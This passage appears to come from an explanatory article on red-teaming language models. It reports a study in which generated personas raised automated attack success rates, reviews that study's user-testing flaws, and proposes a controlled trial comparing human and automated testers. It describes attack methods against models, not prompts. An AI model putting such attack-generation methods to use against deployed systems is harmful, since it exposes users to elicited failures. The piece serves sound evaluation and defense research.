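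Without personas, the original automated method had an average success rate of 15.3% across six target models. The table shows the results after personas were added. The variety score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Personas | Success rate | Variety of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Best single expert, written by the researchers | 25.7% | 0.580 |
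| Experts, generated by the program | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users, generated by the program | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The persona with the highest success rate produced slightly less varied prompts than the original method, while the generated personas of ordinary users produced the most varied prompts but hardly any more successes. A tester who looked only at the success rate would choose the single expert persona and perhaps miss other kinds of failure. But the variety score compares words, so it cannot show whether two prompts exposed different faults or the same fault in different language. GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the results, so responses it tended to misjudge could have inflated the success rates.

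Deng and colleagues then watched 11 practitioners use an interactive version. Each participant spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts by hand, 10 minutes with an automated tool that offered fixed categories, and 30 minutes with the persona tool. The prompts generated from their own personas surprised participants, who said they would not have thought of those directions. One complained that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking.

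The study cannot show that people did better with the persona tool than without it. Everyone did the sessions in the same order, so they had more practice by the time they reached the tool, and they had three times as long to use it. The researchers acknowledge the order problem and suggest a controlled experiment.

Participants who made more edits to the generated prompts had more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.79. One participant made nine edits and had four successes, while another made three edits and had none. Editing may well help, but each edit is also another try, so participants who made more edits would have more successes even if every try had the same chance of success.

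### A fair trial

A better comparison would recruit testers who can work both by hand and with programs, and randomly assign them to use one method, the other or both. This would prevent the most skilled or determined people from all choosing automation, as they may have done on Crucible. Each group would need many testers, because a thousand messages from one person are little evidence of how other people would do.

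Every group would test the same version of the same model, with the same list of goals and the same rules. The budget should be set in money and cover wages, computing and programming time. Testers would log every message so that the researchers could also compare the groups after equal numbers of tries. Part of the budget could go to an open search for harms not on the list.

Experts would grade the responses without knowing which group had produced them. They would see the goal and the model's response. They would see the tester's prompt only if the response made no sense without it, since an unreadable prompt would reveal its origin. They would rate how serious each failure was and how likely an ordinary user would be to encounter it. They would also grade a random sample of apparently unsuccessful attempts, in case a judge or tester had missed some successes. The researchers would then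 rerun each successful prompt several times to distinguish repeatable failures from one-off ones.

Finally, they would sort the confirmed failures by cause and count the faults that both methods found. Suppose the people find 30 faults, the programs find 40, and 12 of these are the same. Together, the two methods have found 58. If they found faults independently, the total number in the model would be about 30 × 40 / 12 = 100. But both methods probably find the easy faults first, so the real total is likely to be higher. If 28 faults were the same, the people would have added only two to the programs' 40, and the developer would have to decide whether those two were serious enough to justify the testers' wages.
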